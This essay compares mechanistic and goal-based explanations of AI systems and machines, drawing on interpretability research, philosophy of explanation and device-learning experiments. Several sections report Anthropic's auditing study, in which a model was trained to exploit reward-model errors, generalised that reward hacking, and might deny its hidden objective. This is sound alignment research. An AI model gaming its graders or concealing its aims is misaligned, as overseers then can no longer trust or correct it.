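
A clock face does the same thing with 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Each hour takes up 30° of the dial, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. In the clock algorithm, a network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply these together, using identities such as

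cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point is near the centre of the dial, in the direction of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. 6 and 7 also add to 1, and their halfway point is near the rim at 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is 30° again. Every pair that adds to 1 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, and the area around that line forms two facing slices of the pizza.

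This method struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their halfway point at the exact centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. The formulas show the same weakness. A network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour dial w is 30°. For the right answer, the part that the formulas share equals 1, which leaves the following scores.

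| Sum | Hours apart | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely learned to add perfectly. The pizza network did this with several circles that had the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle could be close together on another. When the researchers removed all but three circles, the clock network still got every sum right, while the pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% right, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. Someone who knew only that both networks' purpose was to add could not have predicted which would lose more accuracy.

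Later work has challenged the idea that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both networks carry out an approximate version of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that the clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. They also re-examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Its first layer arranged pairs of numbers in the same disc as the pizza network's and responded most strongly to numbers that were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a pizza network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still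 describes the clock and the pizza as two solutions, though it mentions the unifying result.

If the newer analysis is right, the gap between 91.4% and 100% must come from something finer than the choice of algorithm. Even so, systems with the same purpose can behave differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks which receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, arrange them on a doughnut-shaped surface and respond about equally to near and distant pairs. The robot with the reflector and the robot with the camera also share a purpose but behave differently once the hedge is gone. But the history of the clock and the pizza shows how hard it is to establish a mechanism. Everyone knew from the start what these networks were for, but the account of how they worked changed within a few years, even for such a small task.

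### When the obvious reason is the wrong one

A rationale describes what a system's makers intended it to do. Training does not guarantee that a network learns this, because it may instead learn a shortcut, a different pattern that scores equally well in training. The rationale then predicts the wrong behaviour wherever the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different results.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a language model that added chocolate to a sushi recipe. When someone asked why, it explained vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. A cook could have that reason, but a reader who believed it would not expect chocolate in an omelette, and the model put chocolate in omelettes too. The model had been trained on documents stating that reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training, give higher marks to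 recipes with chocolate. The researchers switched the relevant internal features on and off and found that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

This case shows that a plausible rationale can lead to worse predictions than a strange-sounding cause. It doesn't show how often ordinary models give false reasons, because the researchers trained this model to exploit its graders and hide that it was doing so.

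### Looking for mechanisms in networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such causes inside trained networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend it as a search for what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanations, which are common in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) contrasts these explanations with drug trials, which can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Williams and colleagues argue that a key benefit of knowing the mechanism is that it shows how to change or control the behaviour.

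Researchers often test a proposed mechanism by altering part of a network and watching the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower.

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its internal activity as it answered "Paris".
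2. They corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave that answer.
3. They restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back.

Apart from the final layer, a layer in the middle of the network mattered most. When the researchers adjusted it to make the model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower.

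Knowing a mechanism can also help people judge where a model will succeed. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same circuitry it uses for ordinary addition. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) locates this circuitry in 28 neurons of a single layer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the discovery gives people grounds to expect correct answers to untried additions, as long as the circuit still controls the output. That condition matters because a model that used the circuit for some questions may not use it for the next one.

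### Too much detail, too little meaning

Large language models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could use a complete causal account of one. Woodward's theory seems to make this problem worse, because a complete account would answer more what-if questions than a short one and so ought to be the better explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that early versions of the theory can show that high-level explanations are not mistaken, but apparently not that they are ever better.

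Other causal theories include a rule for leaving things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Strevens's proposal, which starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes those that made no difference to whether it happened. If a rock breaks a window, the explanation keeps the impact and omits whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels, as in biology, where a researcher can study an ecosystem, an organ or a cell. They think researchers should choose the level that suits their aims.

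Some philosophers want more detail than this. Carl Craver calls the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a mere "mechanism sketch", because it included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecules responsible. By that standard the pizza algorithm was a sketch too. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues treated one layer of the network as a black box, and confirmed what it did by trying every possible input. Someone who only wants to know which sums the network will get wrong doesn't need the missing detail. Experiments, such as those in which people learn to operate an unfamiliar device, can test whether ordinary people can use even a short mechanistic explanation.

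Critics can also object that even a short explanation has to describe what the parts do. Williams and colleagues note that researchers usually describe the parts of a network as features that represent something, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. On the standard philosophical view, a part represents something only if its function is to carry information about it. Without that function, an explanation would only list numbers that affect other numbers. The critic can conclude that the mechanistic account already included purposes.

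But a part's function is much less than a rationale for the whole behaviour. "The left sensor detects reflectors" gives the sensor a function but leaves out the cyclists. Causal evidence can also do much to establish what a part represents. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence, one about what normally activates the part and the other about how the part affects later processing. One study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activity in terms of a few active features from a list of millions. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The match was imperfect, because other bridges could also activate the feature. Chalmers also reports a widespread belief that neither kind of evidence is enough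 for a complete theory of what representations mean.

### Recovering a goal from the mechanism

The strongest argument for requiring a rationale is that someone could know a mechanism completely and still not know what the system is trying to achieve. Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of algorithms might predict everything an AI system does. But he thinks it would leave out why the system acted, would probably be hard for people to follow, and might miss generalisations, much as Dennett's Martians do. Listing the system's active concepts doesn't reveal its goals either. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

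Chalmers proposes working out an AI system's goals from its mechanism. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers can have nearly all of it about a computer program. Chalmers's "thought logging" system would use the computational facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to produce a running list of its goals and beliefs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would add the system's reasons for each entry, which Chalmers thinks could help ordinary people a great deal. Another would add the internal mechanisms behind each entry, mainly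 for scientists.

A log with reasons would amount to a rationale recovered from a mechanism, but it could recover only the reasons a system acts on. For the robot with the reflector, the log might record a reflector and a four-second halt, but it would never record cyclists. People who want the design rationale would still have to ask the engineer.

Existing methods are a long way from producing such a log. The Eiffel Tower method handles one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose the fact in advance. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. They have recovered the positions of pieces from a network that plays Othello, and when researchers altered the activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network's moves changed accordingly. But training a probe requires knowing the right answers beforehand, and there is no obvious way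 to extend the method from beliefs to goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find single concepts. A chain of thought comes in whole sentences and can include goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of what the model is doing.

Chalmers thinks that most things have several good explanations, and that an algorithmic one will often predict better than one based on goals.

### One objective behind 52 behaviours

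The model that put chocolate in its recipes came from an experiment in which researchers had to find a model's goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly commit, including the preference for chocolate and a preference for variable names that break Python's conventions. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

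The model went on to exploit the other five, and even errors it first read about in a news article in the prompt, such as a liking for unnecessary blocks of code. To check that the model was not simply suggestible, the researchers also gave it articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. It catered to reward models more than to these groups.

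A single objective, doing whatever reward models rate highly, accounts for all 52 behaviours, which had nothing else in common. Someone who knew only a separate cause for each of the 47 trained behaviours could not have predicted the remaining five. An observer who knows the objective and has read the invented documents can predict behaviour nobody has yet seen.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

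| Team | What it could use | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

The hours measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors. After that, a team could easily get the full list from the documents or by asking the model. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

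The first team worked quickly with mechanistic interpretability, but may not have needed it. Its researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that led to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents with an ordinary search of the training data for that sentence. Features had a clearer advantage when the search started from the behaviour itself. A search based on a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes one include some about reward models' errors. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help in principle, and that only more blind trials could show whether it helps in practice. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model for testing auditing methods, described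 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

The audit tested whether experts could discover the model's objective, so it doesn't measure how much people's predictions improve when someone tells them about it. But it does narrow the disagreement over rationales and causes, because the objective is both. As a rationale, it shows why chocolate in an omelette makes sense given what the model had learned about its graders. It also passes Woodward's test for a cause. When the researchers changed what the model read about reward models, its behaviour changed to match, and versions that never saw the invented documents exploited the errors much less. Someone who thinks causal explanations are enough can therefore accept that people need to know this model's objective, and count it among the causes.

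## The case that it depends on the question and the learner

Other researchers think neither the rationale nor the mechanism is always necessary, because what a person needs depends on their question and what they already know. Part of the argument comes from the philosophy of technology. Engineers describe a machine both by what it consists of and by what it is for, and the philosopher Peter Kroes asked whether either description could replace the other.

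### What a machine is and what it is for

Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, argues that technical objects have a dual nature. A screwdriver is a physical object whose shape and hardness physics can describe, and it is also a means of turning screws. The physical description leaves out this purpose, while the description by purpose fits anything that turns screws, whatever its physical properties.

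His main example is the Newcomen steam engine, which began draining mines in about 1712. Steam enters a cylinder and the piston rises. The operator closes the steam valve and injects cold water, which condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushes the piston down, and a large beam transfers the movement to the pump rods.

This account explains why the rods go up and down, but Kroes points out that it does not imply that moving them is the engine's function. Someone could connect the beam to a flywheel and drive spinning machines instead. The engine would then have a different function, though nothing about the steam or the piston would have changed. Nor can the engine's design be inferred from its function, because many designs can drive a pump.

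Each description therefore answers questions that the other does not. A mine owner who wants to take the engine up a mountain needs to know that air pressure drives it, because thinner air will push less hard. An owner deciding whether to run the engine when the mine is dry needs to know only its purpose. *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, which sets out a research programme on the subject, treats both descriptions as indispensable for understanding such objects. That seems right for someone who wants to understand the engine completely, but each owner wants to answer only one question.

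The gap also doesn't show that a teacher has to supply both halves. Kroes is writing about logical deduction, but people also guess. Archaeologists, for example, often work out what a stone tool was for from its shape. Kroes suggests that engineers cross the gap with a practical rule: if starting the engine makes the rods move, then anyone who wants the rods to move should start the engine. A learner who already has the goal can apply that rule without a teacher.

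### Different dependencies, different inferences

Psychologists have found a similar division in how people reason. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, start from the idea that understanding something involves a mental picture of what it depends on. A fawn's white spots depend on its genes, and also on spots having hidden earlier fawns from predators on sun-flecked ground. Knowing about the genes is mechanistic understanding, and knowing about the camouflage is functional understanding. Functional understanding is causal too, because fawns would probably not have spots today if spots had never hidden earlier fawns.

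Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld defend a "weak differentiation thesis", that mechanistic and functional understanding are about importantly different things. They are more tentative about a strong thesis, that these are different kinds of understanding. One argument for the strong thesis is that a thing's function provides a standard for judging it. Someone who knows what an alarm clock is for can judge whether it does the job well, but couldn't judge this from a list of causes alone.

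The choice of explanation depends on the question even if only the weak thesis is true. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow an example from William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings. If something blocks the filings' path to a magnet, they stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. But an observer can't predict Romeo's route from his goal alone.

In *Explanation and inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) tested whether the kind of explanation changes what people infer. In their second experiment, 484 people read about invented organisms and artefacts. One was the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene and attracts butterflies, which help to pollinate it. Everyone learned both facts, but some participants then read a sentence explaining the pattern by the gene, and others read one explaining it by the butterflies. They then read about two more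 speckled plants. One had the same gene, but its speckles served as camouflage. The other had a different gene, but its speckles also attracted butterflies. Participants rated how likely each plant was to share other details of the narp's pattern, such as its high contrast.

On a nine-point scale, people who had read functional explanations rated items with the same function 6.07 on average, while those who had read mechanistic explanations rated them 5.69. Ratings for items with the same mechanism hardly differed (5.57 and 5.67). So an explanation can influence people's inferences even when it adds no new facts, but the effect was small and appeared only for items with the same function. Because the items were invented, there were no correct answers, and the experiment cannot show that either explanation made people more accurate.

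Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report that people rate mechanistic explanations more highly when they expect to reason from mechanisms, and functional ones more highly when they expect to reason from functions. They also describe a risk in thinking about functions, which goes with thinking about a device more abstractly. People who think more abstractly have a stronger illusion of explanatory depth, and these people may be mistaking knowledge of what the device does for knowledge of how it does it.

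### Three things a person can understand about a model

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give the most formal version of the view in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. To find out why experiments on explanations had produced such mixed results, they reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding of models that sort inputs into classes. They found that every measure concerned at least one of three things.

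- The task's decision boundary, written f, gives the right answer for each input.
- The model's decision boundary, written g, gives the model's answer for each input.
- Model error, written z, marks the inputs where those answers differ:

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

A doctor deciding on a treatment wants to know the correct answer, f. The delivery robot's neighbours want to know what the model will output, g, and an engineer looking for faults wants to know where the model is wrong, z, which is where f and g differ. An explanation could improve a person's understanding of one of these without changing their understanding of the others.

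### Four situations

Chen and colleagues relate these things in causal diagrams, with arrows running from causes to effects. The input leads to the model's answer through g. An undirected line links the input to the right answer through f. Arrows from both answers lead to the error.

H stands for the person's task-specific intuitions, which are what they already believe about the subject, such as that older people are less likely to reoffend. These intuitions shape the person's own versions of f, g and z, which produce guesses about the case at hand. At first no arrow runs from the model to the person, so for any given input the person's guesses are unrelated to what the model does.

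The diagram changes depending on whether the person already knows the right answers and whether they see the model's answer. People know the right answers in an emulation task because the model imitates a judgement that they make well, such as naming the topic of an article. In a discovery task, such as picking out fake hotel reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they do not know the right answers. Chen and colleagues represent seeing the model's answer with an operation called "show", which draws an arrow from the model's answer to the person's belief about it and deletes every other arrow into that belief.

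| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | The person knows the right answer and has to guess the model's. | The person knows both answers, and so knows whether the model is wrong. |
| Discovery | The person has to guess both answers. | The person knows the model's answer and has to guess whether it is right. |

The main result follows in a few steps.

1. An algorithm produces the explanation, E, from the model. This adds a path from g through E to the person's guess about the model's answer. When that answer is hidden, an explanation can therefore improve the guess, whatever the person knows about the task.
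2. When the person can see the model's answer, only the right answer and the error are left to work out.
3. In an emulation task the person knows the right answer already, so the explanation has nothing to add about this case.
4. In a discovery task, the explanation is connected to the right answer, Y, only through the input, X, and the model. For someone who has both of those, it does not change the probabilities:

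P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

5. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's answer is the best one it can give. A person with no intuitions about the task can then do no better than accept that answer, with or without the explanation.
6. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. An explanation that cannot improve a person's grasp of the right answer therefore cannot improve their grasp of the error either.

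Unless we assume something about people's intuitions, then, explanations can improve understanding only of the model's boundary. It also follows that in a discovery task, a person working with a model cannot outperform both the person alone and the model alone unless the person has some relevant intuition.

### An alien sorts the news

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with an alien who has to sort articles by topic without understanding human language. Suppose the model labels an article "sport" whenever it contains the word "court".

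| Article | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The basketball team left the court. | Sport | Sport |
| The tennis final moved to an indoor court. | Sport | Sport |
| The judge adjourned the court. | Not sport | Sport |
| Rain is likely tonight. | Not sport | Not sport |

At first the alien can't predict the model's answers. An explanation that identifies "court" as the deciding word lets it predict all four, even though the word is just a string of symbols to the alien. If the alien copies the answers it sees, it gets three topics right. The explanation doesn't help with the fourth, because "court" determines the model's answer for the judge's article in the same way as for the two about sport.

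Someone who reads English can spot the mistake without an explanation, but the explanation is still useful because it shows that the model will probably mislabel other articles about judges. Chen and colleagues' main argument covers one case at a time, and they discuss learning over many cases separately. Developers debugging a model usually know the right answers, so each explained case can help them understand where the model fails.

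### Predicting strangers' incomes

Chen and colleagues describe two ways that intuitions can make an explanation useful in discovery tasks. First, an explanation can activate knowledge that a person already has. For example, someone who learns that a model predicted reoffending from a defendant's race may conclude that the prediction is unreliable. Second, an explanation can expand a person's intuitions. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a clue that a review was fake, because paid writers had made up reviews of Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to mention the city instead of a particular street. Intuitions can also make an explanation misleading, since a reader who relies on the intuition that "Chicago" is irrelevant will reject some correct predictions.

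Chen and colleagues then tested how intuitions affect people's responses to explanations. They recruited 242 people online and asked them to judge whether strangers earned more or less than $50,000 a year, given only each stranger's age and level of education. Participants also saw a predicted answer, with a highlight on whichever attribute had supposedly mattered more to the prediction. There was no real model, so the researchers could choose every combination of prediction and highlight. For 106 of the participants, they replaced "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B" to remove any intuitions about them.

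Participants who saw the anonymous labels, and so had nothing to judge the predictions by, agreed with 70.64% of them, compared with 54.32% for the 136 participants who saw the real labels.

Seventy of the 136 had said beforehand that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. The table shows how often these 70 agreed with each kind of prediction. Its example is a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, but each row also includes the reverse case, a person in their late forties who left education after middle school, with the opposite prediction.

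| Prediction | Highlighted attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because they have the same profiles and predictions and differ only in the highlight. Highlighting the attribute that people thought more important raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, or 10 of 140 judgements. Chen and colleagues point out that the much larger drop further down the table could have occurred even if everyone had ignored the highlights, because the predictions there contradict what participants already believed.

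The experiment measured agreement and could not measure accuracy, because the strangers had no true incomes. It shows that people find an explanation more convincing when it fits their intuitions, which could help or harm them depending on whether the model is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone. This holds for feature attributions and for counterfactuals that an algorithm generates by varying the input, but an engineer's remark that a hedge hides cyclists adds outside information. So do XPLAIN's justifications, which drew on a separate set of facts about the heart. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information. For instance, a system could tell users that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

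The proof also assumes that the model gives the best answer it can. This assumption fails if the model conceals information. For example, Anthropic's recipe model might falsely answer no if someone asked whether it had a hidden objective, and an explanation based on its internal features could correct that answer.

A person without intuitions can still learn a great deal over time. In their discussion of many cases, Chen and colleagues say that such a person's knowledge of the task cannot exceed the model's. But a medical student who caught up with a good diagnostic program would have learned a lot of medicine.

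Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the problem from the other side. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every kind of evidence bears on the right answer. Writing R for the best average score that such an agent can get from some information, they prove that

R(input, model's answer, explanation) = R(input, model's answer)

An algorithm computes the explanation from the input and the answer, so the explanation adds no information about the case beyond what those two contain. It can help people only because they don't extract all of that information themselves. Together, the two results suggest that explanations of this kind improve decisions mainly for people who know enough to use an explanation but have not already worked out what it contains.

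### Why a rationale might help

This suggests instead that rationales work by connecting a system's behaviour to what the listener already knows. "The hedge hides cyclists coming from the left" connects the robot's behaviour to what nearly every adult knows about hedges, bicycles and collisions. A passer-by can use that knowledge to check the reason against the street, and might notice that the robot's next stop has no hedge. "The left sensor picked up the reflector" can likewise connect the behaviour to what a technician knows about sensors. The technician might then realise that a reflector on a parked bicycle could stop the robot too.

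On this account, a rationale helps by connecting the machine to what a person already knows. Other explanations can do this too, but a rationale works for more people. Some psychologists think that people fall back on reasoning about purposes when they are short of time or attention. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe studies in which adults under time pressure accepted scientifically unsupported claims about purpose, such as that water condenses to moisten the air. This tendency makes rationales easy to use, but it also leads people to accept false ones readily.

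Rationales can also fail to help some learners. XPLAIN's point about potassium and automaticity is useful to a physician, but most patients could make little use of it.

### How deep an explanation must go

A causal explanation can never be complete, but it does not need to be if what matters is connecting with existing knowledge. Clancey observes that such explanations have "arbitrarily many levels of detail", and that the one behind the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding theory. He thinks people feel satisfied when an explanation reaches concepts they already know, which he calls "islands of familiarity". How far it has to go depends on their prior knowledge and on how deep an understanding they need.

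The familiar concept is often more general than the thing it explains. One of MYCIN's rules divides the level of protein in the fluid around the brain and spine into five ranges, each with its own weights for and against several types of meningitis. An expert summarised the rule for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and one above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The expert then said more generally that low protein suggests an acute illness and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. The most general version was that infection in the brain's lining stimulates protein production. Each version is less detailed than the one before, but easier to relate to what a student already knows about infections.

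The right depth of explanation changes as people learn. Clancey thinks a student may need a causal model of a disease to understand new associations between symptoms and causes, but would be slow at diagnosis if they reasoned through the model every time. Experts mostly go straight from the evidence to a conclusion, then use the causal model to check that everything fits.

A learner's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation has gone far enough, though. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that research has discredited this story, although it remains a useful memory aid. A student who found it satisfying had no reason to look further. A better rule is to stop when more detail would not change the answer to any question the learner is likely to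 face. A pedestrian needs to know only that the robot stops for reflectors, while an engineer choosing a new sensor for it also needs to know what kind of light it detects.

### What the view predicts

The view that a rationale's value depends on the question and the learner explains little if it can fit every result. Its defenders can say that learners had the right background knowledge whenever a rationale helps and lacked it whenever one doesn't. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions overall. We would expect this result whether explanations help some people with some questions or hardly ever help anyone. To test the view, researchers must measure what people know and choose the questions before anyone sees an explanation.

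For decisions, Guo and colleagues propose collecting people's unaided judgements first and then calculating how much an explanation could add to them:

possible added value = R(people's judgements, explanation) − R(people's judgements)

They applied this to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it, which left room for explanations to help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The possible added value was close to zero for nearly every type of explanation, and the measured changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

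The calculation fits both results, but Guo and colleagues made it after the results were known. It also doesn't explain why highlighting words at random raised accuracy on the fake reviews by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so perhaps they made people read more closely.

The view does make some predictions that experiments could contradict.

1. The best explanation should change with the question. People who know the mechanism should do better when a part breaks. People who know the goal should do better when a flexible system has to find a new way to reach it.
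2. A rationale should help most when people can understand it but would not have thought of it themselves. Experts who could have supplied it should gain little, and so should beginners who cannot relate it to anything they know.
3. Replacing familiar names with labels such as "feature A" should remove most of the benefit of a rationale. Feature attributions should still help people predict the model.
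4. Extra causal detail should stop helping once people can answer the questions they face.
5. When a task requires knowing both how something works and what it is for, an explanation that links the two should do better than either half alone, an idea that Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested with a board game.

The strong claim about rationales conflicts most clearly with the first and third predictions, under which people learn something from explanations that omit the rationale. If people who knew only the mechanism did no better than people given no explanation, even on questions about broken parts, that result would be consistent with the strong claim and count against this view.

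## Evidence from learning to use devices and games

Learning to operate an unfamiliar device is a good test of these predictions because parts can fail and leave the operator in a situation that nobody has explained. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, describe two strong intuitions about the value of knowing how a device works. One is that this knowledge must be very valuable, and the other is that it is useless, since almost everyone can make a telephone call but hardly anyone knows how the telephone system works.

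### A control panel with and without its mechanism

Kieras and Bovair built a panel with a power switch, a selector knob with three positions, two firing buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the 40 participants learned only which controls to operate and in what order. The other half first learned a device model, an account of what happens inside. They read that the panel controlled the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*, and they studied a diagram of how power flowed:

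ship's power → energy booster → main or secondary accumulator → phaser bank

The power switch lets energy into the booster, which feeds both accumulators. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button then releases its energy. One light shows that the ship's power is on. The booster, the main accumulator and the phaser bank each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving energy. The secondary accumulator has no light.

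The device model was mostly a mechanistic explanation, but it included some of the designers' reasons. The ship needed a booster because its ordinary power was too weak to fire the phasers, and it had two accumulators because one in constant use might burn out. The description did not explain how any component worked internally.

Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. They practised each one until they got it right three times in a row. They took two tests that day and a third about a week later.

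| | Learned the device model | Learned only the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one was possible | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

People took 19 minutes to learn the device model, but it saved them only about 13 minutes of training in total.

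Most of the time saved came from three procedures: the first that people learned, and the first two in which one accumulator had failed and the other had to take over. People who knew only the steps needed 390 and 380 seconds to learn these last two, compared with 183 and 137 seconds for people with the device model. This fits the prediction that knowing the mechanism helps when a part breaks. A week later, however, the advantage was uneven. When the secondary accumulator had failed, all 18 people with the device model who returned for the last test responded correctly, compared with 12 of the 19 without it. When the main accumulator had failed, the figures were 8 of 18 and 10 of 19.

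The shortcuts are better evidence of understanding, because nobody had taught them. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. If the booster was broken, for example, the taught procedure was to turn on the power, set the selector, press the firing button and then report a fault. But the booster's light stays off when the power is turned on, and no later component can receive energy, so the operator can report the fault right away. When the command was to fire with the main accumulator, 13 of the 18 people with the device model took this shortcut after a week, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

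People who knew the mechanism did not always use that knowledge. In one fault, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. This meant the phaser bank itself was broken, so trying the other accumulator was pointless. About 80% of the people with the device model and 90% of the others tried it anyway. Kieras and Bovair think participants had settled on a routine of always trying both accumulators. The device model also seems to have encouraged people to declare the device broken without pressing the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of the errors in the group with the device model and 5% in the other group.

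### Working out steps that nobody taught

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the device model helped because people could use it to work out the steps and so reconstruct a procedure they had partly forgotten. They tested this in their second experiment by teaching no procedures. Ten students, five with the device model and five without, had to think aloud as they worked out how to make the light flash.

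The shortest procedure for the main accumulator takes seven actions. All five students with the device model started with that accumulator, and they needed 7.4 actions on average. The other students averaged about 24 actions on their first success. When the experimenters then introduced faults, students with the device model tried 9.2 actions per fault in the first round, and the others tried 23.1. By their last round the two groups were almost equal, at 8.4 and 8.2. So people could learn to operate the panel without any explanation, but only after far more trial and error.

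Their comments show how differently the two groups were thinking. Students with the device model justified their actions by what was happening inside the device, for instance that a switch "applies power from ship to phasers". The others said they were working from left to right or trying whatever remained. All five of them said at some point that the device seemed random or unreliable, and three suspected the experimenters of playing tricks. One student with the device model pressed the firing button before turning on the power. This failed, but he was sensibly checking whether the accumulators still held a charge.

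Kieras and Bovair conclude that a device model helps only if people can infer the operating steps from it. Its depth matters much less, and a superficial, incomplete account can be enough. They add that people make these inferences "given knowledge of the goals to be achieved". Everyone in both experiments knew the goal, because the instructions told them which light had to flash or that they had to fire the phasers.

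### Taking out the reasons

The first two experiments could not show which part of the device model helped people, because the model combined the story, the reasons for the components, and the connections between components and controls. To separate these parts, a follow-up experiment in Kieras (1984), *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, gave 30 people different materials and asked them to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations, eight of them with faults.

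Ten people received the full device model. Another ten received a version without *Star Trek* or any explanation of why the components were there. The phaser bank became a "pulser" and the accumulators "activators", so the names gave no hint of a purpose. The text still described which control affected which path.

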